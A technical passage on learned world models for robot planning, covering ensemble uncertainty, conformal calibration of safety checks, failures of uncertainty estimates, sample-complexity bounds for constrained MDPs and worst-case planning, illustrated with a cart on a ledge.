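The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the second penalises unnecessarily large variances. If the typical error is 0.1 m, a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a loss of −3.6 per transition. A standard deviation of 0.01 m gives a loss of 91, and one of 1 m gives 0.01.

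The networks start from different random weights and are often trained on the data in a different order. The loss pushes them all towards the same predictions near the data but doesn't determine their predictions further away, so those usually differ.

Suppose five networks predict the cart's braking distance on three surfaces. The recordings include plenty of braking on gravel and on ice, but none on wet leaves.

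| Surface | Five predicted means (m) | Average predicted variance (m²) | Variance of the means (m²) | Total (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01, 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| Ice | 2.00, 2.02, 1.98, 2.01, 1.99 | 0.1100 | 0.0002 | 0.1102 |
| Wet leaves | 1.2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 1.9 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.1100 |

The average predicted variance estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and their sum is the total variance. Ice and wet leaves have almost the same total, a standard deviation of about 0.33 m, but the planner should treat them differently. On ice, more data would not reduce the scatter, so the cart has to brake earlier or take another route. On leaves, a few careful test stops could remove most of the uncertainty. Until then, the cart should allow for at least 1.9 m.

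The same gap between the means also matters more when each network predicts little scatter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore measures epistemic uncertainty with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two networks whose means are 0.2 m apart, the divergence is 0.38 if each predicts a scatter of 0.1 m, but only 0.045 if each predicts 0.33 m.

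Researchers tested several uncertainty scores in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. A safety filter overrode actions that looked dangerous or too uncertain.

| Uncertainty score | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
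| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures than using the divergence, but more than three times as many unfinished runs. The largest predicted variance, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, was worse than the divergence in all three respects.

### World models for images

The most common design for images is the recurrent state-space model, which the Dreamer family of agents uses. As *Biased Dreams* sets out, it has four parts. A representation model q computes the latent state z from the previous latent state, the last action and the new image. A transition model p predicts the latent state without the image. Two further networks reconstruct the image o and the reward r from the latent state. Averaged over latent states drawn from q, the loss at each step is

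−log p(oₜ | zₜ) − log p(rₜ | zₜ) + KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

The first two terms favor latent states from which the networks can reconstruct the image and the reward. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction made without the image is from the estimate made with it. The transition model must predict well without the image because a planner has no images of the future. Training takes a lot of data. The models in *Biased Dreams* each learned from a million steps in simple simulated tasks.

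A newer design keeps a large pretrained image encoder fixed and trains only a predictor of the next latent state. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual latent states. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that these predictors output a single point, with no variance. Engineers usually add epistemic uncertainty to either design by training an ensemble of extra predictors on the latent states. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, drawing several predictions from one stochastic model and measuring their spread. That spread includes any randomness the model has learned, so on its own it can't distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the environment.

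Other world models have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues warn that video-generating models may produce realistic-looking videos with incorrect physics. Models built around objects or maps of occupied space represent distances explicitly but can miss rare or hidden objects.

### Building in physical laws

Engineers often know part of the dynamics, and Drgoňa and colleagues describe several ways to use that knowledge. One is to constrain the coefficients of a regression. In a model of an incompressible fluid, for instance, energy conservation requires the coefficients of the quadratic terms to be skew-symmetric, meaning that mirrored entries are equal and opposite. Another is to keep the known equations and train a network to model only the missing part. In an ecosystem model, the equations for each species' own growth may be known, while the network learns how the species affect one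 another. For predicting traffic, a network can estimate a driver's steering and acceleration, and standard vehicle equations then compute the path, so the predicted path never turns more sharply than the car can.

Port-Hamiltonian networks build in an energy balance. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = (J − R)∂H/∂x + Gu

where H is the stored energy, u the control input, J the exchange of energy inside the system, R the losses, and G the effect of the controls. Setting J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ, with networks supplying S and L, guarantees that the predicted system never gains more energy than the controls put in, whatever the networks have learned.

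Such constraints reduce the data needed because they leave fewer coefficients to estimate. In plain least squares, estimation error adds an average of σ²d/n to the variance of the predictions at the recorded points, where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of free coefficients and n is the number of recordings. A general 10-by-10 matrix has 100 free entries and a skew-symmetric one has 45, so the constrained fit reaches the same average accuracy with 45% of the data. If the engineer knows the cart's equation of motion except for its mass and friction, only those two numbers need to be estimated. Neural networks don't follow this formula, so the reduction has to be measured case by case.

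Built-in physics can also help outside the range of the recorded data. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) compares a plain predictor with a video model that integrates learned equations of motion. In unfamiliar scenes, the plain predictor imitated the closest training example, while the video model continued the motion correctly.

Drgoňa and colleagues also show how to keep a learned linear model stable by limiting the factors by which it can stretch distances. If these factors all stay below 1, so does the growth factor L, and prediction errors stop building up. This constraint is sensible for a cart that rolls to a halt, but it would be false for a hovering helicopter, which drifts away if nobody corrects it. A false constraint is dangerous because it makes the model's predictions wrong while understating their uncertainty, and more data won't correct this.

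### The trusted region

The Simulation Lemma assumes a set of state-action pairs that the model describes well, but does not say how to find it. A threshold τ on the epistemic uncertainty u gives an estimate of that set:

trusted region = {(s, a) : u(s, a) ≤ τ}

With a threshold of 0.01 m² on the variance of the means, gravel and ice are inside the region and wet leaves are outside. A threshold on the total variance could not separate ice from leaves. The planner can then treat leaving the region as breaking a constraint. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) define the region by the entropy in a prediction that is due to epistemic uncertainty. They refit the model as new recordings arrive, so the region grows and the agent is allowed to do more. They note that safety in the model carries over to the environment only as far as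 the model is actually accurate inside the region.

The uncertainty score should depend on the state and action that go into the model, not only on the state that comes out. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drove into an obstacle, which never happened in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, and this predicted state closely resembled the training data. In a related test, a score based on the latent state alone classified states as safe or unsafe with 77% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. A score that also used the action reached 92%.

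Small changes to the threshold can greatly affect the accuracy of a learned safety check. With Seo and colleagues' calibrated threshold, the check correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, it correctly classified 96% of the unsafe states but only 85% of the safe ones.

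### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out examples and works with any score. Suppose an engineer has 199 hazards (recorded actions that led to failure) that were not used for training, and a classifier gives each a danger score. The engineer wants to accept at most 5% of future hazards by mistake. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the threshold at the k-th smallest hazard score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down, δ is the allowed error rate and n is the number of held-out hazards. Here k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the robot refuses any action that scores at or above the 10th smallest hazard score.

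To prove this, we rank the new hazard's score together with the 199 old ones. If every order of the 200 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. For a level δ, the rule needs at least 1/δ − 1 old hazards, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

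The 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 independent hazards, the true miss rate for a given threshold will usually be between about 3% and 8%.

The assumption that every order is equally likely is called exchangeability. It holds if the old and new hazards are independent draws from the same distribution and the engineer fixed the score before looking at the calibration data. Successive steps of one episode usually violate it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that model error often rises late in an episode or near contact with an object. Mootz and colleagues therefore take only one hazard from each episode.

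A planner can break the assumption through its own choices. The calibration hazards may come from random actions or an expert's mistakes, while the planner searches for actions that have high predicted reward and pass the check. Suppose it considers 20 hazardous shortcuts with high predicted reward, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the planner may well choose one that does. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions for future work. A partial remedy is to calibrate in a simulator on hazards that the planner proposes, and to repeat this whenever the planner or the model changes.

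Recorded hazards are often too scarce, so many methods calibrate on familiar data instead. Seo and colleagues do this with whole runs. They choose the threshold so that, for most new runs like the training runs, only a small share of steps exceed it. This limits false alarms, but says nothing about how many hazards will pass. A score that is pure chance makes the difference clear:

| | Calibrated on 199 familiar runs | Calibrated on 199 hazards |
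|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the 5% level | 190th smallest score | 10th smallest score |
| What the 5% limits | False alarms on familiar runs | Hazards accepted |
| Result if the score is pure chance | 95% of hazards pass | 95% of safe actions refused |

With a useless score, calibration on hazards gives a robot that hardly moves, and calibration on familiar data gives one that is hardly protected.

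Calibrating a check on hazards limits its miss rate over all hazards together, so the miss rate for one type of hazard can still be much higher. Mootz and colleagues steered a simulated ball through a maze that contained a movable block. A check built on the planner's own latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, close to the 2% they had set, but 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent state. Adding safety labels to the world model's training lowered the miss rate for block hazards only to 11.6%. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels lowered it to 2.9%, and the check refused about half as many safe actions. Measuring the miss rate for each type of hazard is therefore useful.

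Adaptive conformal inference avoids exchangeability by adjusting the threshold during use. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply it to the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next image. After each step, the method updates a working level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the distance exceeded the current threshold and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and λ is a step size. A miss (errₜ = 1) lowers αₜ, which raises the threshold to allow larger errors. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ) for any data. With α = 10% and λ = 0.05, this bound is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps, but 19 points after 100. It counts prediction errors rather than collisions, and the errors can occur all at once. Cao and Bansal also cap the threshold, and their guarantee for the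 capped version again assumes exchangeable runs.

### Where uncertainty estimates fail

The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause to training data without failures. Near an obstacle, such recordings contain only the steering commands that avoid it. As with models trained only on expert data, the model's predictions then depend little on the command, and it predicts a familiar, safe outcome every time. Even when that prediction is badly wrong, it resembles the training data, so the uncertainty score stays low. An ensemble doesn't solve this if all its networks have learned the same weak response to the command. In the paper's tests with a simulated car, disagreement between the networks sometimes fell as the command moved further from the recorded ones.

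Yu and colleagues prove when this must happen. Suppose that changing the command by d moves the true next state by at least md, but moves the prediction by at most Ld, with L smaller than m. Let ε₀ be the prediction error at the recorded command, γ the distance of its score below the threshold, and K the most the score can change per unit of change in the prediction. Then, within the neighbourhood where these limits hold, every command with

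(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(KL)

passes the check although its prediction error is greater than E. With m = 1, L = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.1 and K = 1, for example, every change of command between 0.4 and 0.5 passes with an error above 0.3.

Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model if, in well-covered regions, its predictions respond too weakly to the command. They then let a random controller drive, with a safety check based on one of three scores. The table gives the share of runs without a collision, before and after the change to training.

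| Uncertainty score | Simulated car, 200 runs | Real robot, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 60% → 80% | 24% → 38% |
| Estimated density of the training data | 91% → 96% | 90% → 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% → 44% | 15% → 75% |

The change helped in every case, but ensemble disagreement remained the weakest score in the simulator. On the real robot, the ensemble used a different kind of check, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two. The extra term makes the model respond to commands, but doesn't guarantee that the response is correct.

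A change in the environment causes a different failure. Khan and Šiljak studied a world model with a fixed image encoder on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while the disagreement between three networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

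They found the reason by changing the model's input. The networks receive the last three frames, but replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one changed the prediction error by only a few percent. The networks therefore barely used the block's past motion, which is what would reveal a slippery floor. All the training data had the same friction, so accurate predictions did not require this information. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, since nothing would make its members disagree. Their ensemble was small and trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model, but the published model barely used the block's motion either.

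Cao and Bansal saw the same pattern in a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in one zone as it had in training. Seo and colleagues' ensemble score stayed low throughout the zone, and the car collided. Simpler models have the same weakness. The variance formulas for linear regression and Gaussian processes depend on which inputs were recorded, not on whether the same action still has the same result. If the floor becomes slippery after the model is fitted, the model's error bars stay the same.

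Disagreement can also become a less reliable guide to error as predictions get longer. Khan and Šiljak measured the correlation between how disagreement ranked predictions and how their true error ranked them, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. On the familiar floor, the correlation fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. *Biased Dreams* found that in recurrent state-space models, imagined runs drift towards regions the training data cover well. When runs began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in runs from familiar states, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing. The models also overestimated the reward. The uncertainty of an ensemble on measured states was more useful, because it rose as the ensemble's predictions became unstable.

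Distance from the training data matters even for short predictions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when a trained policy chose the actions. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding a measure of how well the training data covered each case made the ranking worse in both of the paper's transfer tests.

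The most reliable warning in these experiments was the error in the robot's last prediction, which the robot could measure directly by observing what happened. This error doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. The robot can only measure it after acting, so it can't use it to prevent the first bad action, but it can slow down before the next one. Khan and Šiljak think that training on several levels of friction would probably fix their case, although the next environment may differ in some other way. They also suggest checking that the model's inputs reveal a change before relying on an uncertainty estimate to detect it.

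## How much data a reliable model needs

If a danger never appears in the recordings, showing that its rate is below an acceptable level p takes about 3/p trials. A whole model needs far more data because the planner relies on many estimates at once. Requiring no violations at all can multiply the amount of data needed by a hundred or more.

### One rare event

The cart meets its 5% limit on the 20-step ledge if its slip rate is below about 0.256% per step. Suppose the cart has driven n steps on the ledge without slipping. At a true slip rate of p, such a clean record has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

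(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a rate of 0.256%, n is about 1,170 steps, or 59 crossings. After 300 clean steps, the upper bound is still about 1%, and at that rate the cart would fall on 18% of crossings. A careful planner therefore avoids the ledge even though the cart has not yet slipped. If the model only counted events, it would estimate a slip rate of zero, and a planner using it would send the cart across.

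When the number of trials, n, is more than about 30, the upper bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 1%.

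The rule requires a great deal of data when the event is very rare. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles per road death, so a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the requirement is hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

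The 1,170 steps are enough only if no slip occurs. If the true slip rate is 0.2%, which is acceptable, a test of that length has 2.3 slips on average, and only about one test in ten has none. A test that allows one slip takes about 1,850 steps. To have an 80% chance of approving this ledge, the engineer needs nearly 50,000 steps, because the test must distinguish 0.2% from 0.256%, and the number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

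The engineer also has to fix the length of the test in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every slip will eventually get a clean run on almost any ledge. The calculation assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, so clean steps on dry rock provide no evidence about the risk of slipping on ice.

### From one event to a whole model

A planner chooses its route after seeing the data, so the estimates for all the routes it might choose must be correct at the same time. Suppose the cart could slip in 1,000 state-action pairs, and the engineer wants 95% confidence that the probability of a slip is at most 0.256% in every pair. Allowing each pair a 0.005% chance of error is enough. Each pair then needs about 3,860 trials without a slip, instead of the 1,170 needed for a single pair at 95% confidence, which makes 3.9 million trials in total. Nearly all of the increase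 comes from the number of pairs. The extra confidence only triples the trials for each pair, because that number grows logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks.

The general theory has the same structure. Take a model with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such results, reports that finding a policy within ε of the best total reward takes on the order of

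SAH³/ε² episodes

up to logarithmic factors, when there is no safety constraint. Both upper and lower bounds of this order are known. The transition probabilities in this setting may change from step to step, so the model contains SAH separate distributions. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, which gives the 1/ε². Multiplying the three factors gives the result. The 324-demonstration bound for SAM learning grew only with 1/ε, since a single counterexample eliminates a wrong deterministic rule, while a wrong probability shows up only in an average.

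For 50 positions, four actions, H = 20 and ε = 1, the formula gives 1.6 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is enough to plan for one known reward, because the planner needs only the average future reward after each action. Steier notes that planning for any reward specified later requires S times as much data. In the worst case, the cart would need 50 times as much data to be sent to any new destination without more learning.

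### Allowing a small violation, or none

Now add a budget d for the expected total cost, with the cost of each step also between 0 and 1. The theory distinguishes two goals. Under "relaxed feasibility", the policy must come within ε of the best permitted reward, and its expected cost may be as high as d + ε. Under "strict feasibility", the reward requirement is the same but the expected cost must not exceed d. In both cases the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that the following numbers of episodes are enough, up to logarithms:

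- small violation allowed: SAH³/ε²
- no violation allowed: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

The slack ζ is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest policy. If the budget is 5 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 3, the slack is 2.

Allowing a small violation requires no more data, in order of magnitude, than having no constraint. Forbidding any violation multiplies the data required by (H/ζ)². For H = 20 and a slack of ζ = 2, the factor is 100, so the 1.6 million episodes become 160 million. With a slack of 10 the factor is 4, and with a slack of 0.5 it is 1,600.

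This is because the estimated cost is always slightly wrong, so to be sure of staying within the true budget, the planner has to aim for a lower one, d − Δ, where Δ covers the estimation error. One way to lower the cost by Δ is to follow the safest policy on a fraction Δ/ζ of the runs. Each of those runs can lose up to H in reward, so the average loss is at most ΔH/ζ. Keeping this below ε requires Δ ≤ εζ/H. In the example, with ε = 1, the planner must estimate the expected cost to within 0.1 instead of 1, which takes a hundred times as much data.

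"No violation" here means that the average cost stays within the budget. If each fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.05, a policy that falls on 5% of its runs still meets it. For the relaxed goal, the tolerance ε must suit the units of cost. An excess of ε = 1 over that budget would let the cart fall on every run, so an engineer should set separate tolerances for reward and cost.

A hard constraint doesn't fit the theory. Its budget is zero and no policy can use less than that, so the slack is zero and the bound is infinite.

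### Why no cleverer method avoids the cost

A choice between two routes shows why every method needs this precision. A fast route earns 20 points and a detour earns none. The budget is 5 and the detour uses 3 of it, which leaves a slack of 2. The fast route uses either 5 or 5.2 on average, and nobody knows which.

If the fast route costs 5, the cart may always take it, and a policy within 1 point of the best must take it on at least 95% of runs. If the route costs 5.2, the cart may take it on at most 91% of runs, because 3 + 2.2 × 0.91 is about 5. No single policy meets both requirements, so a method that always succeeds must detect the difference of 0.2 in average cost. If exceeding the cost limit by 1 were acceptable, the cart could take the fast route every time without knowing which case it was in.

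Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, use this kind of argument to prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed. They construct a base environment and SA variants, one for each state-action pair, all with the same layout, rewards and costs. Each variant changes a single probability at its pair, by just enough to change which policy is acceptable. Without information about which pair changed, a method has to test every pair, and the number of samples per test grows with the inverse square of the change. This bound matches the upper bound for strict feasibility up to logarithmic factors. It applies to the worst environments of a given size, and a particular robot's task may need far fewer samples.

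### From a simulator to learning by acting

Vaswani and colleagues assumed a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw the same number of next states for every state-action pair and estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
2. Tighten the constraint slightly if no violation is allowed, or loosen it slightly otherwise.
3. Put a price on the cost and find the policy with the best reward after paying it. Raise the price if the policy costs too much in the model and lower it if there is room to spare. Repeat many times.
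4. Return a mixture of the policies found, which picks one of them at random at the start of each run.

The method needs ζ to choose how far to tighten, but can estimate it to within a factor of 2 from additional samples. The bounds count single transitions and use discounting, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), but they grow with the same powers of the horizon, the third if a small violation is allowed and the fifth if none is.

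A real cart can't be placed halfway along a ledge at will. It has to get there by acting, so a method that learns this way must decide which parts of the environment to visit. Liu and colleagues show that this doesn't change the order of magnitude of the data needed. Their algorithm refits the model whenever the number of visits to any state-action pair at a given step has doubled. It also adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions, which makes the planner more likely to choose them. The simulator's lower bound still applies because a simulator can imitate acting step by step, so any agent that beat the bound by acting would also beat it when run inside the simulator.

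The formulas are useful for comparing problems, but their constants make them unsuitable for budgeting a test campaign. In the example with 50 positions and δ = 5%, one part of the bonus stays above 1, the largest reward a step can earn, until the cart has tried an action more than 50,000 times in the same state at the same step of the episode. The 1.6 million episodes, spread evenly, would provide only 8,000 such tries.

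The guarantee also covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. During learning, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of rarely tried actions. This makes an unfamiliar ledge look safer than the data suggest, so the cart may drive onto it. Liu and colleagues bound the total violation over training, but they add up the differences between expected cost and budget, so episodes under budget can cancel out episodes over it. With a budget of 5, a cart whose expected cost is 8 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half has a total violation of zero.

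The returned policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all episodes, including the earliest. The mixture as a whole meets the budget, but the policy drawn from it on a given day may not.

### Larger models, more constraints and endless tasks

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a system with continuous measurements, which has infinitely many states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) avoids this by assuming that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in k known features. This replaces the factor SA, the number of state-action pairs, with k². With a million state-action pairs and 50 features, the factor falls from a million to 2,500, although the bounds contain one more power of the horizon.

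*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives a method for handling m constraints at once. It needs m times as much data as a single constraint would if small violations are acceptable, and m³ times as much if they are not. For five constraints, that is 5 or 125 times as much data. The cubic growth probably comes from the method rather than the problem, because an earlier zero-violation bound that the paper cites grows only in proportion to m, though it has an extra power of the horizon.

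Some systems, such as a chemical plant, run without episodes and have to keep their long-run average cost within a limit. For these, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the horizon with B + h, where B bounds the average time before the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and h bounds how much the starting state can affect the long-run total. The slack ζ is measured per step, and forbidding violations multiplies the data needed by 1/ζ². This agrees with the earlier example, since a slack of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is again 100.

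In the table, H is the effective horizon wherever the theory uses discounting. The online row counts episodes and the others count single transitions.

| Setting | Small violation allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Learning online | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Simulator, k linear features | k²H⁴/ε² | k²H⁶/(ε²ζ²) |
| Simulator, m constraints | mSAH³/ε² | m³SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
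| Simulator, long-run average | SA(B + h)/ε² | SA(B + h)/(ε²ζ²) |

### Fixed data sets

A learner with a fixed set of recordings can't collect the missing cases, so the bounds also depend on how well the recordings cover the desired policy. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, measure this coverage with a coefficient C\*, which is essentially Ross and Bagnell's coverage factor for the best permitted policy.

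For m constraints and a fixed slack per step, one method needs on the order of (S + m)C\*H⁴/ε² recorded transitions to find a near-best policy with no violation. In the worst case, any method needs at least about (S + m)C\*H³/ε² transitions to avoid risking a substantial violation. In both bounds, SA replaces S + m when SA is smaller.

The factor S + m appears because, with S states and m constraints, some best policy uses only one action in most states and at most m extra actions overall to balance the constraints. The recordings only need to cover the state-action pairs that this policy uses. With 50 positions, four actions and one constraint, that is at most 51 of the 200 pairs, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

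The method considers only policies that visit each pair at most ψ times as often as the recordings do. If ψ is smaller than C\*, the search may exclude the best policy, and the guarantee against violations weakens. Since C\* is usually unknown, Chen and colleagues start with a small ψ and double it until the resulting policy passes a safety check and further doubling adds almost no reward.

The recordings must also cover some policy that stays well inside the limit, because an expert who always goes right up to the limit provides no evidence about how to back away from it. Chen and colleagues prove that this slack is necessary. Without it, every algorithm has some environment in which its expected violation shrinks no faster than the inverse square root of the number of recordings, and so never reaches zero.

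Methods that adjust a penalty weight on the cost have a further difficulty with fixed data, because they must estimate the cost of every policy they try on the way to the answer. An early policy might send the cart along the ledge on every run, and the recordings may not cover that even if they cover the best policy well. A wrong estimate then moves the weight in the wrong direction. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids this by searching directly over how often a policy should visit the recorded state-action pairs. The method needs coverage of only one best policy, and its data requirement grows with 1/ε². It works with general function classes, including neural networks, provided the class can represent the value of every policy. The returned policy may slightly exceed the budget.

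*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieves strict feasibility with general function classes by tightening the budget by an amount proportional to ε. However, Ko and colleagues list it among the methods that need data covering more than the best policy. Under the version of its guarantee that doesn't require slack, the policy may slightly exceed the budget and the data requirement grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

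For linear models, the recordings can cover a situation that never appears in them. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) measures coverage by features. If the features determine what happens, recordings from one ledge count as evidence about another ledge with the same features.

### When the model is a neural network

Even a 64 by 64 greyscale camera image has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values, so a bound that depends on the number of states is useless for a world model. Steier warns against applying the bounds for linear models to deep networks, even though a network's last layer is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. The theorems assume that the rewards and transitions are linear in the features. Arbitrary deep-network features break that assumption, so using the bounds can create false confidence.

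More data of the usual kind may not help, because planning is harder than ordinary prediction. Prediction needs only a model class that contains the right answer and data that vary in every direction of the feature space. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, explains that such data may not be enough for planning, even if the class can represent the value of every policy exactly, unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Data that cover the states and actions of every policy guarantee success if they come from running a policy, but not if they are isolated transitions from an arbitrary source. This is a good reason to keep whole runs together.

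The bounds are still useful for comparisons. Steier sums up most of them in a rule of thumb, which is not a theorem:

data ≈ coverage × complexity × (a power of H) × (1/ε²) × log(1/δ)

For a neural network, the complexity is unknown, but the other factors still show which requirements need the most data. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles the data needed, while halving ε quadruples it. Under a strict constraint, doubling the slack may reduce the data needed by three quarters, so a wider track or better brakes can help more than months of recording. If the error stops falling as recordings are added, the likely causes are poor coverage or an unsuitable model.

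Steier suggests estimating coverage before using a policy, for instance with leverage scores, the φᵀA⁻¹φ term in the variance formula for linear regression. If coverage is poor, the engineer should collect more data before using the policy. When the score is computed from a network's features, it is only a warning sign, because those features may omit what makes a situation new.

The number of failure-free test runs needed to show that failures are rare doesn't depend on the model. If an engineer freezes the network and the planner, runs them 59 times under independently drawn conditions like those of actual use, and sees no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk of failure per run is below 5%. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Retraining the network creates a new system, so the test must start over.

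## Planning with a margin for model error

The model is somewhat wrong even with plenty of data, so a careful planner allows for the error in its plan. It can plan for the worst model that fits the data, keep extra distance from every limit, or penalise plans that pass through regions where the model is poor. Worst-case planning and extra distance come with proofs, but in the experiments below, the largest system with a proven margin had 22 state variables. Penalties work with camera images and very large networks, but the resulting policies still break constraints.

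### The worst model that fits the data

Suppose the cart has taken the same action n times in the same state, and p̂(s′) is the share of those attempts that ended in s′. The plausible distributions for this pair are the ones close to the recorded shares:

𝒫(s, a) = { p : ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ w }

The engineer chooses the width w so that the true distribution lies inside the set with high probability, and w shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A plausible model P takes one distribution from each of these sets. The planner then solves

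max over π of [ min over P of U_P(π) ], subject to P(failure within H steps) ≤ δ for every plausible P

The policy must meet the risk limit in every plausible model, so if the true model is one of them, the policy also meets the limit in the real environment. The bound then holds for every plan at once, so comparing many plans doesn't cause over-optimism.

Searching over policies and models together looks hard. Leaving the risk limit aside, it becomes easy if each state-action pair can have its worst distribution independently of the others. The planner can then work backwards from the horizon, one step at a time:

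V_t(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′)V_{t+1}(s′) ]

This takes little longer than ordinary planning, and a similar calculation gives the worst-case risk of any given policy. However, the method combines worst cases that cannot occur together. If a car's mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg, the method assumes the car is heavy whenever it brakes and light whenever the wind pushes it.

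The ledge shows how overcautious this makes the plan. Suppose the cart has crossed all 20 steps 59 times without a slip, which is enough to meet the 5% limit with 95% confidence. A planner with a separate set for each step has 59 clean trials per step, so its upper bound on each slip rate is 4.95%. If it assumes the worst rate on every step, the risk of a fall is 64%. If all 20 bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the risk is 87%. The planner is guarding against a model that the data rule out, since a ledge with a 64% risk of a fall would produce 59 clean crossings in a row only about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

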